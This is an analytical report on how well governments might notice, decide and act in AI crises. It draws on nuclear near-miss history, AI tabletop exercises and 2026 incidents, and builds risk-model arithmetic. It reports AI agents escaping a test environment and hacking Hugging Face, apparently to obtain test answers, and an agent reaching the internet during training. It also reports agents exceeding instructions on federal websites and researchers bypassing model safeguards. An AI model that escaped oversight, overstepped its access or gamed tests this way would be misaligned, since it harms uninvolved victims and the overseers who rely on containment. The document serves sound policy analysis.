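Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that the effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. Those who thought "we nearly had a disaster" became more cautious, while those who thought "the system coped" took more risks. People could see Goldsboro either way, because five safety devices failed and one worked. The experiments used hypothetical decisions, so they don't show how strongly a near miss would affect an agency with professional investigators. They still give us a reason not to assume that an agency gets safer each time it escapes disaster.

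Governments did learn some lessons from nuclear and biological dangers, at very different speeds.

| Change | What prompted it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline" | The Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Ten months |
| An order to put coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe | Members of Congress found weapons poorly guarded at NATO bases in late 1960 | About 18 months |
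| A rule that no American could be alone with a nuclear weapon | Studies of unauthorized use in the late 1950s | A few years |
| An end to routine American flights with nuclear bombs on alert | The Goldsboro crash, January 1961 | Seven years and several more crashes |
| Confining the smallpox virus to two laboratories | The Birmingham outbreak, August 1978 | About six years |
| A single US Air Force command for nuclear bombers and missiles | The Minot flight, August 2007 | Two years |

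Some of these measures had large gaps. The two-person rule could not work in a single-seat fighter, as the flights over Alaska showed, and the Soviet Union introduced locks on its weapons much later than the United States did. Lewis and colleagues warn that the hotline gives a false impression that rivals can always communicate when it matters. In a crisis, rivals still distrust one another, and their leaders may have only minutes to act.

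Countries also repeated each other's mistakes. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing a radar station to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. In November 1979 an American technician loaded a training tape into a live computer, which then reported a huge Soviet attack. Secrecy would have kept the Americans from learning from the Soviet error. Three more malfunctions set off the American warning system within months of the 1979 alarm, according to *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019). Podvig could not establish whether Soviet and Russian institutions learned from their accidents, because they published no systematic account of what happened.

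### What applies to AI

The nuclear record is most relevant to the risk that AI will mislead people during a military confrontation. In 1979 and 1980, American officers dismissed false alarms after checking other radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. This check works only if the other sources are independent. Two AI systems trained on the same data might make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

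Petrov could doubt his computer because he understood its weaknesses. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct. An officer might have no specific reason to overrule the system, especially if it had been right many times. The Soviet rule of waiting for confirmation is a better model than relying on another officer to doubt the alarm, as Petrov did, because the rule would work even if the officer believed the alarm.

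Every alarm of a nuclear attack in the Cold War was false, so an officer who dismissed all of them would have been right every time. The record therefore includes many cases of officials successfully holding back, but none of officials recognizing a real attack and stopping it. Waiting is much less likely to help with a runaway AI system, because an official who treats a real escape as another false alarm could give the system time to copy itself. The nuclear cases are evidence about whether officials can avoid a reckless response, but forecasters need other evidence about whether officials can shut down a runaway model in time.

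AI also lacks some of the features that made nuclear weapons manageable. A warhead doesn't copy itself or try to defeat its locks, and the government that owns it usually knows where it is. Private companies develop most advanced AI and can keep their near misses secret, as military units did. The two-person rule would be fairly easy to adapt, since a company could require two employees to approve any transfer of a model's weights. But the rule would protect more against a careless or malicious employee than against an AI system that found another way out.

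A hotline between Washington and Beijing could help either government explain that an attack by a runaway system was not deliberate. *Surviving the Unmanageable* argues that empathy, restraint and clear communication helped prevent nuclear war, but that leaders can't simply carry these conditions over to today's more complicated crises. It recommends putting more effort into preventing crises than into managing them.

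The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how quickly governments have to learn. Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough that a lesson from 1961 was still useful in 1968. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, governments might have time for something like the hotline, but not for a reform that takes as long as ending the alert flights did.

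## Using AI crisis exercises and the AI incidents of 2026

Nuclear history can't show how officials would handle a runaway AI system. Forecasters can find closer evidence in exercises, where people play officials in an imagined AI crisis, and in the real incidents of 2026. The imagined crises are severe but the players have nothing at stake, while the incidents had real but so far small consequences.

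### Exercises with officials and experts

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the president's senior advisers during a crisis involving AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them as they work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options prepared by their staff, and recommend what the president should do.

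In the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, rogue AI agents carried out a worldwide cyberattack. Smith and colleagues found that participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government's current capabilities would not be enough. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI, because the AI had already spread so widely. They wanted the government to have fast technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan ready in advance.

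RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which was run six times, tested judgment about AI more than emergency response. In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that would have bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Better information would have helped both groups but might not have made them agree.

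*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 serving senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

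The European officials had not agreed on when an AI incident became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their countries' infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies in a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Government policy in the games was usually slow and reactive. Rivals sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, usually after governments intervened, but they found it hard to trust one another and often cheated.

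### Why exercises don't give a success rate

Role-play is good at exposing confusion. If two players each think the other has to order a shutdown, the same confusion probably exists in government, at least when the players do similar jobs in real life. An exercise can also reveal a missing phone number, an untested legal power or a decision that depends on information only a company has. One run is enough to find such a problem, and officials can then check whether it is real.

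The outcome of the crisis is much less informative because the designers choose how hard the exercise is. In Robot Insurgency, the AI had spread widely by design, so players' pessimism about stopping it partly reflects the scenario. If teams contained a rogue AI in three out of four runs, that 75% success rate would mostly reflect the designers' choices, since giving the AI one more hidden copy might have reduced it to zero and giving officials one more day might have raised it to 100%.

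Repeating the exercise doesn't solve this, because four runs of one scenario show how much teams differ but don't capture the variety of real crises. Players also aren't tired, frightened or worried about their careers, and they may not behave like the people they represent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

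The findings from Intelligence Rising should be given even less weight because they are the three lead facilitators' reflections, collected through an independently run, structured interview process, rather than a count of what happened in each game. The game is also partly meant to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so it isn't a neutral test of whether those risks are large.

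Forecasters can still use the exercises to predict which tasks officials will handle badly. The exercises suggest that officials will have trouble identifying the attacker, depend on developers for information, lack a threshold for acting, and make policy after the event. The US government faced all four problems in 2026.

### Mythos and the order of June 2

In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws. It withheld Mythos from the public and in April launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access for defensive work. Anthropic therefore noticed the danger first. The US government knew about it by the time of the public announcement, but it is unclear how much earlier officials had learned of it or how many agencies they told. CISA did not get early access to Mythos.

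The government had no general power to make a company submit a model for testing before release. It was also on bad terms with Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published in early May, reports that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier, which effectively blacklisted it. The White House was now preparing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite this. It briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for vetting new models, and on May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

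President Trump was due to sign an executive order later in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he signed a narrower version on June 2. The May draft would have given the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the signed order allows up to 30 days and that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

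Executive Order 14409 had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process for developers to share these models before release. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes this process voluntary and rules out using that part of the order to create a mandatory license. The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian agencies' computers. The Treasury had the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

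A government that had spent a year removing AI rules wrote a plan with deadlines and named agencies within about two months of Mythos becoming public. That is quick compared with the nuclear reforms. But the order is about models that are good at hacking, and its test doesn't measure whether a model will act against its operators' intentions. Outsiders also have little way to check how well agencies did the work, because much of it is classified.

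### Switching off two models in June

On June 12, ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licenses, the government in effect imposed one. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or to Fable, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public with stronger safeguards. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone late that day (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

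Officials learned from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* identifies the company as Amazon. It is unknown how long officials took to act on the warning or whether they tested the method first.

Their legal authority was doubtful, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The department relied partly on a power over emerging technologies and partly on rules meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to apply those grounds to every foreigner in the world. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and Congress was considering a bill to change that.

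The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day with stricter filters, and Mythos returned for a limited group of American organizations.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that the US government can get a dangerous model switched off quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. It is only moderately good evidence about a runaway model, because Anthropic complied at once and controlled the servers, and neither model was trying to stay on. The order targeted foreign access but also cut off Americans. The public record doesn't show whether officials had found a clever way to get a worldwide shutdown or had misunderstood how the service worked.

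### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien describe it in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models attacking an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own.

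| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About July 9 | The models escape from the test environment |
| July 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face, whose staff detect and stop them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible |
| July 18 or 19 | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
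| July 23 | A White House official says the president's technology adviser has been briefed; members of Congress propose a kill switch |
| July 28 | OpenAI discloses that the models had also broken into accounts on other services |
| July 31 | The leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a detailed technical report |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that Hugging Face had told law enforcement by July 16, so the government knew about an attack by an unidentified AI agent before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, citing Reuters, also reports that the FBI learned of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. It is unknown whether the FBI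 then made progress in identifying the attacker. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that the bureau declined to comment.

For those five days in July, people knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack, but not where it came from. RAND's players had identified this problem. The delay did little harm at Hugging Face, but if the victim had been a power company and the United States had been in a confrontation with China, five days would have been long enough for officials to blame the wrong country.

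Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the attack because the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked part of its review of more than 17,000 recorded events. It switched to a model it could run itself. A government team could have the same problem unless it had arranged unrestricted access beforehand.

The government could investigate the hacking as a crime, but no federal law required OpenAI to report it, and Covino and colleagues thought the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, which gave officials informal leverage. It isn't publicly known whether they used it.

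The White House's visible response in the first days was to monitor the situation. In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, described earlier. The act would apply when a model took a risky action its developer did not intend, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six House members separately proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits.

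Giving Homeland Security the legal power to use a kill switch would not have helped in July, because the department would not have known which company to use it on. The attack ended on July 13, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have connected it to the company until at least five days later. Better detection, or a duty to report escapes within hours, would have helped more in this case, though a reporting duty would have had no effect until OpenAI noticed the escape.

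Later disclosures made OpenAI's monitoring look worse. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The subcommittee's leaders expressed concern in a bipartisan letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

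Much remains unknown. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior, but their work did not cover earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response, TechSpot reports. Congressman Greg Casar called OpenAI's written answers of August 31 "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar escapes there have been, either. Anthropic later confirmed three comparable incidents with its own models, and there were later reports that a Meta model and a Chinese model had also escaped. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) points out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, so the public may be seeing only the "tip of the iceberg".

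### The unpublished testing framework

On August 4 the White House met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller AI companies to go over its framework for testing models before release. The June order had set a deadline of August 1, so officials were roughly on time. But they did not plan to publish the framework, and companies could choose whether to take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

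Officials may have had a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, but that would not explain hiding the whole process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework, which officials had finalized in August, was still unpublished. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right was by then asking for its release.

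This event was a planned policy, so nobody had to notice an emergency. The government already knew about the danger, could only ask companies to cooperate, and used that to set up a regular process. How the tests work, who passes, and what happens to a model that fails are unknown. A forecaster can count the framework as evidence that the agencies and companies have met and agreed on some procedure, but not that the procedure would catch a dangerous model.

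The framework excludes models that anyone can download, Coleman reports. European officials had faced the same gap in the second turn of their exercise. In July, experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) thought it would be only months before such models could do what OpenAI's had done. Excluding them may be realistic, since the government can't recall a model after its release, but it leaves defenders to cope with whatever models are released.

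The framework may also test models too late. The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before the framework existed, and they became publicly available on July 9. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the escape that began at about the same time. The review may still have been careful, since OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards and a more capable, unreleased model was also involved. But a test shortly before release can't prevent an accident inside the company months earlier. CNAS wanted the White House to extend the June order to powerful models that companies use internally.

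CNAS (2025) had expected voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as companies had more to lose by being open. Tech Policy Press similarly objected after the breach that developers still largely decided for themselves how to test their models and disclose incidents. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that some lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". It was, but the improvised reviews in June and July gave officials practice before they wrote the framework.

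In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request may have protected American networks, but it also delayed a second opinion from the much better funded British institute.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could get a warning to the president faster, but it could also make it harder for the center to send a warning the president doesn't want.

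### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline during training reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as most use of those models with software tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not get online. The pause ended on October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account OpenAI published in November.

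OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, and there is no public sign that any government ordered or requested it. The US government had no established power to order one. It is also unclear when the US government first learned of the September 20 escape.

OpenAI did contact the government that week about another matter, warning agencies that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It disclosed this hours before it announced the wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and that the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website. Neither OpenAI nor the government has made clear whether either agency had noticed the agents before the warning.

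The same week, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Both are evidence about political will. A forecaster should count the pause in the estimate of how often developers stop by themselves. It was not a government success, because a company carried it out, or a failure of government competence, because nobody is known to have asked officials to act.

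### The lattice cryptography results

On November 30, Anthropic published an internal model's findings about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One was a new quantum attack on some mathematical problems of the kind these methods rely on. Governments and companies were already moving to lattice-based standards, so a serious flaw would have been expensive and dangerous.

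The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, immediately published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack did not break the two main US standards. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organizations to keep moving to the new encryption. On December 3, NIST, which sets those standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

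Anthropic noticed first, and the US government knew by November 30 at the latest. NIST didn't need emergency powers, because its job was to judge the evidence and tell people whether to change course. The panel worked so fast that it had probably seen the papers in advance, but it's less clear whether NIST had. NIST had recently lost hundreds of employees and still gave a clear answer in three days, so staff cuts across an agency don't necessarily ruin a particular team.

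The response went well partly because the circumstances were favorable. Computers had checked the proofs, so the experts could concentrate on what the results meant. Everybody knew which agency was responsible. The developer volunteered the information, and the attack needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale, so officials did not have to stop an attacker that night. Some of the credit also belongs to the panel rather than the government. NIST's confidence could still prove wrong if the attack improves faster than expected.

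The contrast with July is still useful because governments can arrange for the same things in other AI dangers: a developer that reports promptly, experts who are ready, and an agency that knows its job. European officials had also found that giving specific, practical information to the people most exposed worked better than broad warnings or silence, and the advice to keep moving to the new encryption was that kind of information.

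### Scoring the responses

The response chain separates what went well from what went badly more clearly than a verdict on each event.

| Step | Favorable reading | Critical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies brought officials the June warning, the July attack and the summer incidents on federal websites | No agency is known to have noticed any of the dangers first |
| Interpret | NIST assessed a difficult result in three days | OpenAI, not the government, publicly identified the source of the July attack |
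| Decide | The Commerce Department acted on the June warning without waiting for a new law | Officials still had no public threshold for intervening in a loss of control |
| Act | Two leading models were offline on the day of the order | The order cut off every user, and its legal basis was weak |
| Learn | Agencies had a testing framework about two months after the June order | It is secret, voluntary and excludes open models; the kill-switch bill had not become law |

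Noticing looks like the weakest step, but the government's failure to notice first is not very informative, because companies hold the logs. It is more worrying that OpenAI took nine or ten days to find evidence of an escape from its own systems. Forecasters who assumed a leading developer would notice within a day should now assume a longer delay, at least for the first hours of a crisis when no victim has complained. OpenAI has since promised more monitoring, so assuming a delay as long as July's may be too pessimistic for 2027.

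Governments' record of making decisions in a crisis is hard to judge. The United States has a public scale for cyber incidents that runs from level zero ("white") to level five ("black"), which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes a draft update of the national response plan that uses this scale. CISA released the draft in December 2024 and had not finalized it by late November 2026. Under the plan, the FBI would lead the investigation and CISA would help the victims.

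That scale measures expected harm, which suits an ordinary cyberattack. A model that escapes and does little damage might get a low score, even though its escape shows that a more capable model could also escape and cause far more harm. Officials who followed the scale correctly could therefore treat a serious warning as routine.

Several items in the critical column reflect political will more than competence. Trump chose to postpone the May order and keep testing voluntary, and even a fully competent agency would have had to follow those choices. The quality of the June order, the speed of NIST's assessment and whatever the FBI did between July 16 and July 21 are better evidence of competence. The FBI's work is the closest thing in the record to a government investigating a runaway system, but it is also what outsiders know least about.

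The favorable reading is strongest when a company cooperates and the question is clear, so a forecaster should give it more weight for software flaws that a developer finds and reports. The critical reading is strongest when nobody knows what has happened. It should get more weight for loss of control, because a system that is trying to escape has reason to hide.

### Why these events don't give a rate

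The government's success rate in these events depends on how strictly its responses are scored. Leaving out the September pause, in which the government had no known role, there are five responses: the spring reaction to Mythos that led to the executive order, the June shutdown, the Hugging Face breach, the August framework and the lattice results. A generous scorer might count all but Hugging Face as successes, while a strict one might count only the lattice results.

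With a uniform prior, as in the nuclear calculation, the estimated chance of success next time is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of events plus two. The generous scorer gets 71% and the strict one 29%. Their estimates differ only because they count different outcomes as successes, since both scored the same events.

The five responses are also closely related. One administration handled them all within about eight months, they involved mostly the same agencies, and three of them concerned Anthropic's models. The August framework even carried out part of the June order. If $n$ events have outcomes with an average correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, they carry roughly as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

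$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the events have a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, five of them provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent events. If we keep each scorer's share of successes but use this smaller number, the generous estimate falls to 64% and the strict one rises to 36%. Both are now closer to the 50% where they started, as they should be with so little evidence.

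The events are also not a random sample of AI crises. People heard about them because a company disclosed them or a victim complained. Such a sample would leave out any case where an agency quietly persuaded a developer to fix a problem before anyone was hurt, and any escape that nobody has discovered. Two of the five events involved making policy under no immediate threat, which is a different job from containing an emergency.

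The timings are safer to use than the success count, because people who disagree about whether the government did well can still agree on the dates. OpenAI took nine or ten days to find the escape, Anthropic took a day or less to comply with the June order, and NIST's statement took three days. Each figure is a single observation of one particular task, so a forecaster should put a wide range around it. None of them measures how long officials would need to stop an AI system that was still running, on servers they had not yet found, when the first call came in.

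## Building government competence into the risk model

A forecaster who has judged how well officials would notice, decide and act still has to turn those judgments into a probability of catastrophe. The arithmetic is simple, but it's easy to credit governments with preventing disasters they couldn't affect, or to treat failures with a shared cause as independent.

### An illustrative model

All the numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance of a serious AI incident during the forecast period, and a 0.40 chance that the developer fails to contain it. The government can then respond. If it also fails, there is a 0.25 chance that the incident becomes a catastrophe. There is also a 0.02 chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a separate route that no government response can affect.

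A competent government notices the incident in time with probability 0.9. If it notices, it decides on an adequate response with probability 0.8, and it then carries out that decision with probability 0.8. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. A weak government has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so its chance of success is 0.15. With $s$ for the chance of success, the total risk is

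$$P(X)=0.30\times0.40\times(1-s)\times0.25+0.02$$

The risk is 3.27% with a competent government and 4.55% with a weak one. If there is a 0.4 chance that the government is competent, the weighted average is 4.04%. Adding the 0.02 slightly overstates the total. If the two kinds of catastrophe were independent, the risk with a competent government would be 3.25% instead of 3.27%.

### How much detail to include

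The simplest way to include government is to apply a single discount to the part of the risk that governments can affect. Without any government response, the risk in the example would be 5%, of which governments can affect 3 percentage points. They succeed 32% of the time on average, and cutting the 3 points by 32% gives a total of 4.04%, the same as before. A discount is enough for a quick estimate or for checking somebody else's. The usual mistake is to apply it to the whole 5%, which gives 3.4% and credits governments with preventing catastrophes they could not have affected.

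A conditional branch uses separate estimates for a competent and a weak government, as in the 3.27% and 4.55% above. This is enough when the evidence is about the government as a whole. If an election or budget cuts change the forecaster's view of the government, the forecaster only has to update the 0.4.

A chain of tasks also splits each government's success into steps. The extra work is worthwhile when the evidence is about one task, such as an audit showing that an agency has too few investigators. Adding steps doesn't always improve the estimate, because a forecaster who cautiously gives each of many steps a 90% chance will get a low overall probability whatever the evidence. For example, a government with an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 capabilities that some loss-of-control scenarios require would have only a 28% chance of having them all.

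The most detailed option lets competence change after warning shots. Suppose developers fail to contain three incidents in a row, and a weak government has a 30% chance of becoming competent after each one that does not end in catastrophe. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%, compared with 42% if the government never learns. Learning helps so little partly because it cannot reduce the 17% risk from the first incident. Forecasters need this kind of model when they expect several incidents over many years, and they should also allow for reforms that fade. A branch or a chain is enough for a forecast of the next twelve months.

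### Steps that fail together

A forecaster who is unsure whether the government is competent can find the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of noticing, deciding and acting for each type of government, then taking the weighted average of the two results. With a 0.4 chance that the government is competent, this gives 0.4 × 0.576 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.320. Averaging each step first gives a figure that is too low. The average chance of noticing is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.72, and the averages for deciding and acting are both 0.62, so multiplying the three gives 0.277.

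The first method is wrong because it doesn't update the chance that the government is competent after each success. Before the incident, that chance is 40%. Competent governments notice more often, so once the government has noticed, the chance that it is competent rises to 50%, and the chance of an adequate decision is 0.65 instead of 0.62. After an adequate decision, the chance that it is competent rises to about 62%, and the chance that it acts effectively is 0.68. Multiplying 0.72, 0.65 and 0.68 gives the correct 0.320, allowing for rounding. In this example, the mistake raises the estimate of total risk only from 4.04% to 4.17%, because most of the risk comes from elsewhere.

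Assuming that backups fail independently can make the situation look safer than it is. Suppose each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time and any one of them would prevent a disaster. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause that disables all three. They then fail together about 1.1% of the time, or about ten times as often. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

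Six nuclear warheads left Minot unnoticed because of a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford, warns that judging risks in words alone usually hides such connections. An earthquake, for example, shakes every part of a building at once. In an AI crisis, several agencies might all rely on the developer's account of what happened. A runaway system that disrupted government communications would make it harder to notice, decide and act, all at once. The best way to model a common cause is to give it its own branch, with lower probabilities of success for every step it affects.

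### Linking management to failure

Engineers faced a similar problem when they realized that badly managed people cause many failures in well-designed machines. *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) describes a method called System-Action-Management, which grew out of studies of an explosion on an oil platform, the space shuttle's heat shield and surgical anesthesia. The analyst first models the physical system, then the human decisions and actions that affect it, and finally the management that influences those people.

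The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates the method with an oil tanker that loses power and runs aground. The basic model includes the chances that the engine fails, the ship drifts out of control and the hull breaks. The analyst then makes those chances depend on maintenance quality and crew skill, which in turn depend on budgets and how the company manages its staff. In a model of an AI crisis, the system would be the escaped AI and the servers it runs on, the actions would be those of officials and engineers, and management would include hiring, training and rules about who may order a shutdown.

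The anesthesia study has the clearest published result. Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues (1996), in *Patient risk in anesthesia*, estimated how often healthy patients in modern Western hospitals die or suffer brain damage because of an anesthesia accident. Their formula is

$$P(A\mid O)=\sum_i\sum_j P(S_j\mid O)\,P(I_i\mid S_j)\,P(A\mid I_i,S_j)$$

Here $A$ is an accident and $O$ is the hospital's policy. $S_j$ is the state of the anesthesiologist, such as tired or badly trained, and $I_i$ is the event that starts the trouble, such as a disconnected breathing tube. A policy changes the risk only by changing how often anesthesiologists are in each state.

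The researchers estimated 7.12 accidents per 100,000 operations. Testing all experienced anesthesiologists every three years, and retraining those who failed, would cut the risk by 29%. Yearly practice on a simulator would cut it by 16%, and random drug tests by only 1%, although the researchers had expected drug abuse to be one of the main problems.

The simulator result can be reproduced with simple arithmetic. Experts estimated that an experienced but inadequately trained anesthesiologist was in charge of 12% of operations, with a risk of 13.4 accidents per 100,000, compared with 0.67 for an anesthesiologist with no problems. They expected simulator practice to reduce the 12% to 3%. Moving 9% of operations from the higher risk to the lower one would prevent about 1.15 accidents per 100,000, or 16% of the total.

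Unsupervised trainees handled 4% of operations but accounted for more than a quarter of the risk. Similarly, a usually competent government might be most at risk during a holiday weekend or a change of administration. A forecaster who models only its typical performance would miss this risk.

The state of the anesthesiologist appears twice in the formula, because an anesthesiologist in a bad state both causes more emergencies and handles them worse. The illustrative AI model leaves out the first effect by giving both governments the same 0.30 chance of an incident. The model understates the value of competence if competent regulators also prevent incidents, but it may overstate that value if a competent government is more likely to build dangerous AI itself.

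Many of the anesthesia numbers are expert guesses. The main experts thought an unsupervised trainee was ten times as likely as the average anesthesiologist to put the breathing tube in the wrong passage, but other experts doubted the ratio was that high. Paté-Cornell and colleagues could still compare their total with real accident rates. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so a forecaster who borrows the model's structure has less reason to be confident in the results.

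### Multipliers for time, stress and training

SPAR-H, a method that analysts use to estimate human error at American nuclear plants, starts with a standard error rate and multiplies it by a number for each condition that makes the job harder or easier. The standard rate is 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. If $p_0$ is the standard rate and $m_1, m_2, \dots$ are the multipliers, the error rate is

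$$p=p_0\times m_1\times m_2\times\cdots$$

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the values, some of which are below.

| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| Extra time | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Extreme stress | × 5 | × 5 |
| Little training or experience | × 10 | × 3 |
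| A lot of training or experience | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| No written procedures | × 50 | × 50 |

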